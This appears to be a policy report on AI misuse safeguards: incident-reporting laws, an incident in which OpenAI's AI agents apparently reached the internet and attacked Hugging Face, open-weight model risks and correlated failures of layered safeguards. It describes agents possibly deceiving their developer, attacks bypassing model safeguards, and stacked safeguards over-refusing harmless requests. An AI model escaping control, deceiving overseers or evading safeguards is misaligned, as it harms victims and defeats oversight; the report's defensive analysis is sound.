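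Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it could contain the main model involved quite thoroughly. The model was an internal prototype, so the company could deactivate it, encrypt it and restrict researchers' access, as OpenAI (2026) explained in an update on July 28.

### What companies have to report

Both companies disclosed the break-in publicly, but it's doubtful that US law required OpenAI to report it to a government. Three sets of rules now set deadlines for reporting AI incidents:

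| Rules | In force | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | The state |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | August 2025 | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | European AI Office |

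The deadlines for New York come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. As first signed in December 2025, the Act allowed fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but the specific deadlines are in a voluntary code. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary of the code, companies that sign it must describe the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. They must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. California requires only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and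 whether it involved internal use of the model.

The deadline matters only if the incident counts. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), and this leads to death or injury.
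- Harm results from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
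- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Most misuse falls outside this list. The dating-app fraud and the Grok images don't seem to fit any of the four categories, and neither would another espionage campaign like the one in 2025. Tumbler Ridge doesn't appear to fit either. The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, so it wouldn't require a provider to tell the police about a user who was threatening to shoot people.

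The Hugging Face break-in is a closer case. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the four categories require actual harm, so only the fourth could apply. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, and the test wasn't designed to make them attack a real company. But the incident injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so it's hard to show that it demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's law and a similar one in Illinois use the same definition, so New York's shorter deadline wouldn't have helped.

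California's emergency office agreed that the law didn't apply. Its deputy director for homeland security told a state hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. By then, OpenAI had published its own account, so the gap in the law didn't keep this incident secret. But Mission Local also mentions a May attack in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. The public learned of OpenAI's link to that attack only when Reuters reported it months later.

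### What they have reported so far

There's almost no public record of what companies have reported under SB 53. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and the public can file reports confidentially, but it doesn't give a count. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the text on Counsel Stack. Cal OES must publish an anonymised summary each year from January 1, 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists none filed early. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

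A summary with no incidents would be hard to interpret. It could mean that no serious incidents had happened, that companies hadn't noticed them, that companies had noticed but not reported them, or that the definition excluded them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, says California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

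OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company has a reason to want its competitors to follow the same rules. Arnold and Llerena note that when reporting is voluntary, companies that share information face more scrutiny than those that don't. California sued OpenAI over the break-in in November, the Los Angeles Times reported. The suit may well be justified, but other companies could conclude that they are safer keeping quiet.

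Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that reveal something unexpected, such as a dangerous new capability or a security failure, even if nobody was hurt. A company could send a brief notice during an emergency and the details later. They also want agencies to have the power to investigate. The independent researchers OpenAI invited to study the break-in had agreed not to examine how well the company had responded, so they couldn't answer some of the most important questions.

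### Does reporting reduce later harm?

Other industries have required or encouraged incident reports for decades, with mixed results. Aviation shows what can happen without them. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

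The US set up a confidential reporting system for the whole aviation industry in 1976. It is run by NASA rather than the agency that punishes pilots. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Flying has become far safer since then, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the reports.

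In medicine, reports have sometimes clearly prevented harm. The US approved a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants, in August 1998. By the following July, the national reporting system had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in vaccinated babies. Health officials suspended use of the vaccine, further studies confirmed the link, and the manufacturer withdrew it. Hospital reporting systems have a weaker record. *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed the research and found some evidence that these systems changed procedures, but little evidence that they improved patients' outcomes.

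The closest comparison may be laws that require companies to tell people when someone has stolen their data. US states adopted these laws at different times. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compares states with and without them, and estimates that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6% on average. That's a modest effect, but writing to customers is cheap compared with most security measures.

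Reports help most when somebody has the time and authority to act on them. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) says the state's expert group warned that governments may lack the resources to monitor reports, and that "adverse events" are hard to define. A broad definition could send the emergency office more trivial reports than it could handle. But aviation's reporting system depends heavily on near misses, which SB 53 mostly leaves out. When OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet in late May, they knew of nobody outside the company who had been hurt, and six weeks remained to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

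## Which layers remain when anyone can download the model?

People who download a model's weights can run it without an account, so the developer can't watch what they do, limit their use or take the model away from them. They can also remove its safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the resulting risk of misuse as "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous abilities.

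### What is left of each layer

Some people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can monitor and limit accounts much as OpenAI does. Most people who want to use a very large model have to do this. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.5 terabytes, or the memory of about 19 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. Smaller models are easier to run privately. GLM-5.3, from Zhipu (known outside China as Z.ai), has 320 billion parameters and would need only two or three such chips.

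| Layer | Open model run by a hosting company | Open model on the user's own hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | The host can set them | Only the speed of the hardware |
| Account-level detection | The host can monitor and ban accounts | None |
| Watermark | The host can add one | Only if the user keeps it |
| Incident response | The host can ban accounts and warn victims, but can't withdraw the model | Victims and the authorities act without a provider's help |
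| DNA synthesis screening | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Patching, payment checks, image removal | Unchanged | Unchanged |

A ban by a hosting company achieves less than a ban by Anthropic, because the banned user can get the same open model from another host. Someone who loses access to Claude has to get a new account or settle for a different model.

Hardware speed isn't much of a limit either. The dating-app studio's messages came to about 117 a minute. If each was 40 words long, a single AI chip running a small model could probably have written them all.

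Incident response loses its best source of warnings, which is the developer's access to attackers' conversations with the model. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic had the attackers' conversations with Claude, so it could tell organisations that they had been attacked. If the attackers had used a downloaded model, each victim would have had to notice the intrusion itself. A developer that discovers a problem in an open model can publish a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it.

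Outside layers still work, but they may face more attacks. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model turned these fixes into working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Users couldn't have protected themselves by updating, because the update didn't exist yet. Mozilla can reduce the danger by delivering fixes sooner after it publishes them.

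### How far do open models trail?

The best hosted models are still more capable than the best open ones. Researchers usually express the difference as a lag, the time between a hosted model first reaching a test score and an open model matching it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open-weight and hosted models on December 3, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading hosted model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

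The lag changes constantly. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the lag then grew by a day every day because no better open model came out. Earlier releases show no steady trend, with lags of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

The research organisation Epoch AI gets similar results with its own index. Its *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

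Open models are further behind at hacking. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as hosted models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October 2026. The two studies used different tests, so we can't conclude that the gap widened over the summer.

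All these figures depend on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which could make open models look better than they are. Raschka's comparison covers only public hosted models, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

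Two models with similar scores may not be equally useful to an attacker. The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated cyberattacks, each with several stages, and it completed three of them at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), but the model failed every attempt at the other ten. Open models can be very cheap to run, though. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro made less progress on average, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

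### How often do abusers switch?

Bengio and colleagues reported that people who make sexual images of children already rely heavily on open models. These people have a strong reason to avoid hosted generators, which can block their requests and report them. They also lose little by switching to open models, because image generators can run on a home computer.

The evidence from published cases of other kinds of misuse is mixed. The operator of the virology platform sent biology requests to more permissive models. But the weapons group in Yemen kept using Claude even though it blocked many of their requests, and the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used stolen keys to reach Claude when they could have downloaded a model for free. Both groups presumably thought a better model was worth the risk of getting caught.

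We can't estimate from these cases how often abusers use downloaded models, because almost all of the cases come from companies that host models. Those companies see the abusers who stay and rarely learn where the others went. Police could help by recording which models they find on seized computers, although criminals who get caught may not be typical.

Abusers will probably switch from hosted models to open ones more often, because hosted models' safeguards are improving and an open model only has to be good enough for the job. Writing romance scams doesn't require the best model available, though breaking into a well-defended company might.

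### The adaptation buffer

Open models eventually catch up, so keeping a dangerous capability on hosted models only delays its spread. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments and companies should plan for this. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In that time, people know what abusers will soon be able to do and can build defences.

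She starts by observing that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while matching any particular level of performance gets much cheaper. Misuse usually depends on reaching a particular level, such as being able to help a novice attack the power grid. A government that wanted to restrict this ability forever would have to control a few large data centres at first, then ordinary companies' servers, and eventually people's home computers. Epoch AI's figures support her. In August 2025, it found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less before.

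Toner compares this to a world where nuclear bombs needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute similarly argues that restricting access is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads the defences across society.

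Toner would use the buffer to build defenses outside the model. For hacking, she suggests helping operators of critical infrastructure change their security practices, and getting the best models into widely used defensive software before attackers have anything similar. For biology, her examples include DNA synthesis screening, disease monitoring and stockpiles of protective equipment. She offers all of these as illustrations, since she isn't an expert in either field.

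Project Glasswing was a fairly direct attempt to use a buffer. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to the project's members because of its skill at building complete cyberattacks. The members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before a comparable model became widely available, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). By late September, Anthropic considered GLM-5.3 strong at building such attacks too. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but the lag of about five months is close to AISI's and Epoch AI's figures.

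Five months was enough time to find many flaws but not to fix most of them. In early November, about two months after GLM-5.3's weights came out, most of the findings Anthropic had reported to maintainers were still unpatched.

Suppose a hosted model finds a flaw on the day the model is released, and an open model can find the same flaw 180 days later. Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws known to be under attack. At that pace, the maintainer has 93 days to check the report and release a fix if even half of the organisations are to be protected in time.

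Biological defences can take longer to put in place. The new US policy on DNA synthesis screening won't fully apply until October 2027. If open models trailed by seven months in biology too, a dangerous ability that appeared in a hosted model in November 2026 would be available to download in June 2027, before the policy fully applies. AISI warns against extending its hacking results to other fields, so the lag in biology could be quite different.

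Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open releases of new capabilities. Researchers can get better at predicting which dangerous abilities are coming, so that work on defences starts earlier. Stopping illicit distillation should also help, if Anthropic is right that Moonshot and Zhipu used Claude's answers to improve their own models.

She doesn't promise this will work. AI could advance so fast that several new threats arrive together, or a new technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. She claims that using the buffer well is a better bet than trying to restrict access indefinitely, and the record so far supports her. But the Glasswing figures suggest that a few months will achieve little unless somebody pays for fixing flaws as well as finding them.

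### What developers do before release

Developers of open models have to do most of their safety work before publication. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and held back the weights for about two weeks of extra security checks. KrASIA reports that the company planned to initially limit the most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, security industry partners helped evaluate the model before Zhipu released the weights.

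Two weeks is long enough to discover that a model is dangerous, but organisations typically need months to install patches. The safeguards in the released model were also weak. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. AISI, which doesn't sell a competing model, also found that the safeguards in GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro barely hindered its testing.

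Another approach is to keep the model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They searched the training data for terms associated with biological threats. The stricter filter removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the main training data. A gentler filter sent some of those documents to a classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

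The filtered models did worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, but just as well on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually failed within a few hundred steps.

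That was a big improvement, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it. Filtering therefore helps most against novices who don't know what to look for. The models were also tiny by current standards, with less than a four-hundredth of Kimi K3's parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger models.

Moonshot used a similar idea for hacking in October 2026, when it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

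| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new model still improved on its predecessor by 48 percentage points, about a sixth less than the 57 it would have gained without filtering.

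This is probably because hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying hard to improve. Knowledge of particular pathogens is easier to separate from the rest of what a model learns. Filtering may therefore work better for biology than for hacking, though one small experiment and one company's test aren't enough to establish that. An abuser could also download DeepSeek's model instead, so one developer's restraint reduces the danger only if the others are restrained too.

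### What defenders and researchers gain

Open models also help defenders, as when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in. A hospital or law firm can run an open model without sending confidential data to anyone, and no provider can change or withdraw it. AISI says some of its safety research requires access to weights, and O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could study them. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, describes farmers in East Africa who use a small model on a phone to diagnose diseased cassava plants without an internet connection.

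People disagree about whether the gains to defenders outweigh the help to attackers. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that fast. The slow pace of patching supports Papadatos. But defenders can also use the stronger hosted models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged the best of these significantly more capable at hacking than GLM-5.2.

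For most models, the benefits of openness seem worth the risk, since their abilities are already widely available. For the few that would give attackers something new, a developer could offer the hosted version to everyone but hold back the weights for three months or more, instead of two weeks, while defenders use the model to find and fix flaws. Researchers and companies that need the weights would have to wait. A developer that waited alone would also lose users to competitors that released sooner, so the delay would probably need an agreement or a rule. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of new models reportedly doesn't cover open ones.

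## Do the layers fail together?

An abuser who runs a downloaded model escapes every provider-side layer at once. Other circumstances can also make several layers fail together, and even many layers then give much less protection than one would expect from their separate miss rates.

### Why overlap matters

Suppose two layers check the same harmful cases and each misses 10% of them. If their misses are unrelated, the second layer also misses 10% of whatever gets past the first, so 1% get past both. If they miss the same cases, 10% get past both and the second layer adds nothing.

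Most pairs probably fall somewhere in between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula that covers the whole range:

share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

p₁ and p₂ are the two layers' miss rates. The failure correlation, ρ, measures how strongly the layers tend to miss the same cases, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together). If both miss rates are 10%, the square root is 0.09, so at ρ = 0.4 the share of cases that both layers miss is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09, or 4.6%.

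| Failure correlation | Cases that both layers miss | Share of the first layer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 54% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.4, the second layer is still worth having, since it catches more than half of what the first one misses. But a planner who multiplied the miss rates would expect 1% of cases to get through, when the real figure would be nearly five times as high.

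A low correlation isn't always reassuring, because ρ can't reach 1 when the layers' miss rates differ. If one layer misses 5% of cases and another misses 50%, ρ is only 0.23 even when the weaker layer misses everything the better one misses and so adds no protection.

Independent failures reduce harm only when every layer has to fail for harm to occur. An abuser who can try several competing AI providers needs only one to answer. If five providers each miss 10% of dangerous requests independently, the chance that at least one answers a given dangerous request is 41%, compared with 10% if they all missed the same requests. Providers therefore can't rely on differences between their safeguards for protection, and gain more from sharing what they detect.

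### Common causes

Engineers use the term "common cause" for a single fact or event that makes several components fail. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method*, a help page for reliability software, gives examples such as vibration, contaminants, wrong calibration and poor maintenance. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the nuclear industry has led work on this problem since the 1970s because common causes can undo the benefit of spare equipment.

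The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that come from common causes. Suppose a power station has two backup pumps, and each fails 1% of the times it is needed. If the failures were unrelated, both pumps would fail 0.01% of the time. If β is 10%, a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that stops both, which happens 0.1% of the time. Adding the small chance of two separate failures (0.9% × 0.9%) brings the total to about 0.11%, or 11 times the first estimate.

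A third pump would only reduce the total from 0.11% to 0.10%, because a common cause that stops the first two pumps stops the third as well. Halving the rate of common-cause failures would reduce the total far more. When failures are rare, β nearly equals ρ in the formula above, so even a correlation of 0.1 can account for most of the cases in which everything fails.

A shared flaw is a bigger problem in software than in hardware. Wyman and Johnson, in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, point out that hardware components with a shared weakness often fail at different times, which has helped reactor safety systems cope with such failures. Duplicate systems that run identical software can fail at the same moment because each copy contains the same error.

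### Separately written programs

An obvious remedy is to have different people write versions of the same program separately, run the versions side by side, and use the majority answer. This works well if the versions' errors are unrelated. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that condition.

In one experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

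Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 if their errors had been unrelated. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

In one pair, a program from the University of Virginia failed 323 tests, and a program from the University of California, Irvine failed all of them too. By chance alone, the two would have been expected to share less than one failure. The correlation between their failures is only 0.59 because the California program also failed 613 other tests.

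About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders and checked for only one. Even the program by the student with the most experience of such systems shared several faults with the others. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

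The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that a system built from several versions may be less reliable than multiplying the versions' failure probabilities predicts, and that reaching a given level of reliability may take more versions than expected.

### Hard cases are enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown mathematically why separate teams don't guarantee separate failures. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a particular case. If two versions are chosen independently, the chance that both fail on that case is θ². Averaging over all cases gives:

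share that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The chance that both versions fail on the same case is the product of their failure rates plus the variance, which measures how much the cases differ in difficulty. Unless every case is equally hard, the versions will fail together more often than multiplication predicts, even if their developers never communicated or used the same sources.

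Layers of protection can fail together when some harmful cases are harder to catch than others. Suppose nine in ten harmful cases are easy and each layer misses 4% of them, while one in ten is hard and each layer misses 64% of those. Each layer then misses 10% overall. If two such layers miss cases independently within each group, 4.2% of harmful cases get past both, and nearly all of these are hard cases. The correlation between the two layers' misses is 0.36.

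If the numbers stay the same but the hard tenth of cases for one layer is easy for the other, only 0.64% of cases get past both layers, compared with 1% if their misses were unrelated. A defender therefore gains most from a second layer that does well on the cases that are hard for the first.

When some cases are harder than others, it can take many more layers of the same kind to compensate. Eckhardt and Lee worked through an example where a majority vote had to fail less than once in a billion cases. Five versions would have been enough if their errors were unrelated, but with varying difficulty it took 17. They had to assume how difficulty varied because hardly any data existed. A majority vote also differs from a stack in which any one layer can block a request, but the general problem is the same.

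### Measurements on AI safeguards

In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed published measurements of how much model-level safeguards overlap. They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model that is fairly willing to answer harmful requests, and used automated attacks to try to get 100 such requests past each one.

An attack may keep succeeding on the same requests whatever protects the model, so the researchers also ran the same attack three times with no safeguard as a baseline. The correlation between two of these runs averaged 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation distinguishable from that baseline. Five of the 21 pairs were above it, but by at most 0.026, while the baseline itself varied by 0.094 depending on which two runs they compared.

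The safeguards still weren't independent. Most of them missed many of the same requests, but the researchers couldn't attribute the overlap to any particular combination. Some requests were much easier to get answered than others, and that difference explained 71% of the association between the safeguards, excluding pairs with the strongest one. On a second model, which refused far more often, it explained only 34%, so varying difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

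The researchers then combined the six weaker safeguards and attacked them as a whole. The result was worse than any estimate from the separate tests:

| How the figure was obtained | Requests that got through |
|---|---|
| Multiplying the six separate miss rates | About 14% |
| Counting requests that beat all six in separate tests | 47% |
| Attacking the combined stack | 57% |
| The best of the six on its own | 65% |

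Counting the requests that get past every layer when each is tested separately is much more accurate than multiplying the layers' failure rates, but it still underestimated how many got through. One reason is that some safeguards change a request before it reaches the next one, so their separate results don't fully predict how they perform together. Adding five layers reduced the share of requests that got through only from 65% to 57%.

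The seventh safeguard was a separate model trained to judge both requests and answers. It let through 3% on its own, and all seven together let through 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But the same safeguard let through 19% against a second kind of automated attack, so a defender can't treat its miss rate as fixed.

The extra layers also caused many false alarms. With all seven in place, the system refused 83% of a set of harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. It refused 26% with only the strongest safeguard and 8% with none.

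Both models were small and several years old, so these percentages won't carry over to current commercial systems. The safeguards also all acted on the same model, while many downstream layers don't involve a model.

Layers that work in different ways may be less likely to fail together. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, October 2026) found that two AI judges checking an AI agent's actions were worth about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, while a fixed set of rules plus one judge was worth about two. Nobody was trying to defeat those checks, so the result may not hold against a determined abuser.

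### What could defeat several downstream layers at once?

No public study seems to have measured how strongly failures are correlated across layers as different as account bans, DNA synthesis screening and software patching. The formula requires knowing how both layers perform on the same cases. An AI provider sees the conversation and a DNA supplier sees the order, but hardly anyone can match the two.

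Rare failures are also very hard to study. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence when failure rates must be extremely low. Suppose two layers each miss one case in 1,000. If they are independent, both will miss the same case one time in a million. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher, a tester would need about three million cases without a joint miss, and there will never be that many attempted biological attacks to study.

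The closest evidence on a downstream layer comes from comparing DNA screening tools, which are versions of one layer rather than separate layers. Laird and colleagues compared six tools and found that three dangerous sequences each got past two of them. Unrelated misses would have produced about two such sequences, so the tools were close to independent on natural DNA. But AI-redesigned proteins could have got past much of the screening software then in use, because it all looked for resemblance to known sequences. Layers that seem independent on familiar cases can therefore still share a weakness to new ones.

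For the downstream layers as a whole, we can only infer likely common causes from individual cases. Five seem important.

Several checks may depend on the same proof of identity. A stolen API key can weaken both rate limits and account-level detection, as in the ShinyHunters case. An official email address from an institution with a secret weapons programme could satisfy both an AI provider's trusted-user programme and a DNA supplier. The supplier's software would still flag a dangerous sequence, but the employee who reviews the flag might clear it because the customer looks respectable.

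Detecting misuse at the account level, tracing watermarked posts to an account and warning an attacker's victims all rely on the provider's logs. All three lose much of their evidence at once if the provider has promised to keep no data, if the logs are incomplete or if someone tampers with them.

Layers that rely on the same classifier can fail together. When Anthropic's classifier blocked the chikungunya grant application, it also gave investigators the lead that uncovered a covert platform. Using one classifier for both purposes is efficient as long as it detects the danger. If it doesn't, the user gets an answer, investigators get no lead, and searching old conversations with the same classifier won't find the case either. Duplicate safety systems that run identical software have a similar problem. Leads from outside the company help because they don't depend on the classifier.

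A shared list can have the same effect. A dangerous DNA sequence missing from NIST's list of sequences of concern could get past every screener that relies on the list.

Alotaibi and Ahmed note that in security the common cause of failure is the adversary, who can look for weaknesses the layers share. Skill can also make layers fail together without a deliberate search, just as hard cases can. Suppose 5% of abusers are highly skilled, and each of three layers misses 80% of them but only 5% of everyone else. Each layer misses about 9% of abusers overall, so if the layers failed independently, fewer than one in 1,000 abusers would get past all three. If the layers fail independently only within each group, about 2.6% of abusers get past all three, and more than 99% of those are highly skilled.

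These invented figures are based on the assumption that the same people are good at beating every layer, which is less likely when the layers require different expertise. Someone who can stay hidden inside a company's network may know nothing about proteins. A state can hire both kinds of expert, so skill is probably a stronger common cause of the layers failing together for government programmes than for people acting alone.

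Provider-side layers all fail together when an abuser runs a downloaded model on their own hardware. If 20% of abusers do this, three provider-side layers that each miss 10% of the rest will still miss just over 20% of all abusers, and a fourth would barely lower that figure. A layer outside the provider that missed half of all cases, independently of the others, would cut the total to about 10%.

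The table gives a rough judgement of how each cause affects four of the layers.

| Common cause | Rate limits | Account-level detection | DNA synthesis screening | Software patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or stolen identity | Weaker | Weaker | Customer check weaker, sequence check unaffected | Unaffected |
| Missing logs | Unaffected | Much weaker | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Classifier blind spot | Unaffected | Weaker | Unaffected | Unaffected |
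| Skilled adversary | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker if the skill is in biology | Weaker if the skill is in hacking |
| Model on the user's own hardware | No longer apply | No longer applies | Unaffected | Unaffected |

The two provider-side layers share three causes of failure. DNA synthesis screening and software patching, which operate outside the provider, have fewer causes of failure in common with them. This suggests that a provider-side layer and an outside layer usually make a better pair than two provider-side layers, but only where both can stop the same harm. Patching, for example, does nothing about a pathogen.

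### Choosing layers that fail differently

Dung and Mai (2026) argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that researchers should often favour safety methods whose failure modes (the conditions under which they might not work) differ from those of existing methods, even if the new methods are individually less reliable. In their extreme example, ten methods each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated.

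Their paper is about training AI systems to behave safely, but the reasoning also applies to downstream layers. Suppose a defender has one layer that misses 10% of cases and can add a second. One option also misses 10%, but its misses have a correlation of 0.6 with the first layer's because both rely on the same evidence. Together, the two would miss 6.4% of cases. The other option misses 30%, but its misses are independent of the first layer's, so the pair would miss only 3%. The less accurate layer is therefore the better choice. It would still be slightly better if it missed 60% of cases, since the pair would then miss 6%.

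Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven failure modes, such as AI systems colluding with each other or pretending to share human goals. They judged that the three methods easiest to add to current training share almost all of their failure modes, while some of the more distinctive methods would be costly or make AI systems less capable. They call the comparison exploratory, and it rests on their own reasoning rather than experiments. It suggests that defenders end up with similar layers because the easiest layer to add is usually one that uses the data and software they already have.

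One objection is that this way of thinking suits accidents better than attacks. Unlike a storm, an intelligent adversary can search for cases that every layer misses, or cause unrelated failures at the same time, so a correlation measured on ordinary cases could be badly misleading. If two layers both miss only one kind of request in 10,000, an abuser who has found it can send it every time, even though one sending requests at random would rarely hit it.

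The August study gives this objection some support. When the attack targeted the six safeguards together, it succeeded more often than expected from how much their failures overlapped in separate tests. An adversary who can make many attempts with little effort and see the results will probably find any gap. The Russian espionage group whose AI agents kept rebuilding detected malware had a similar advantage.

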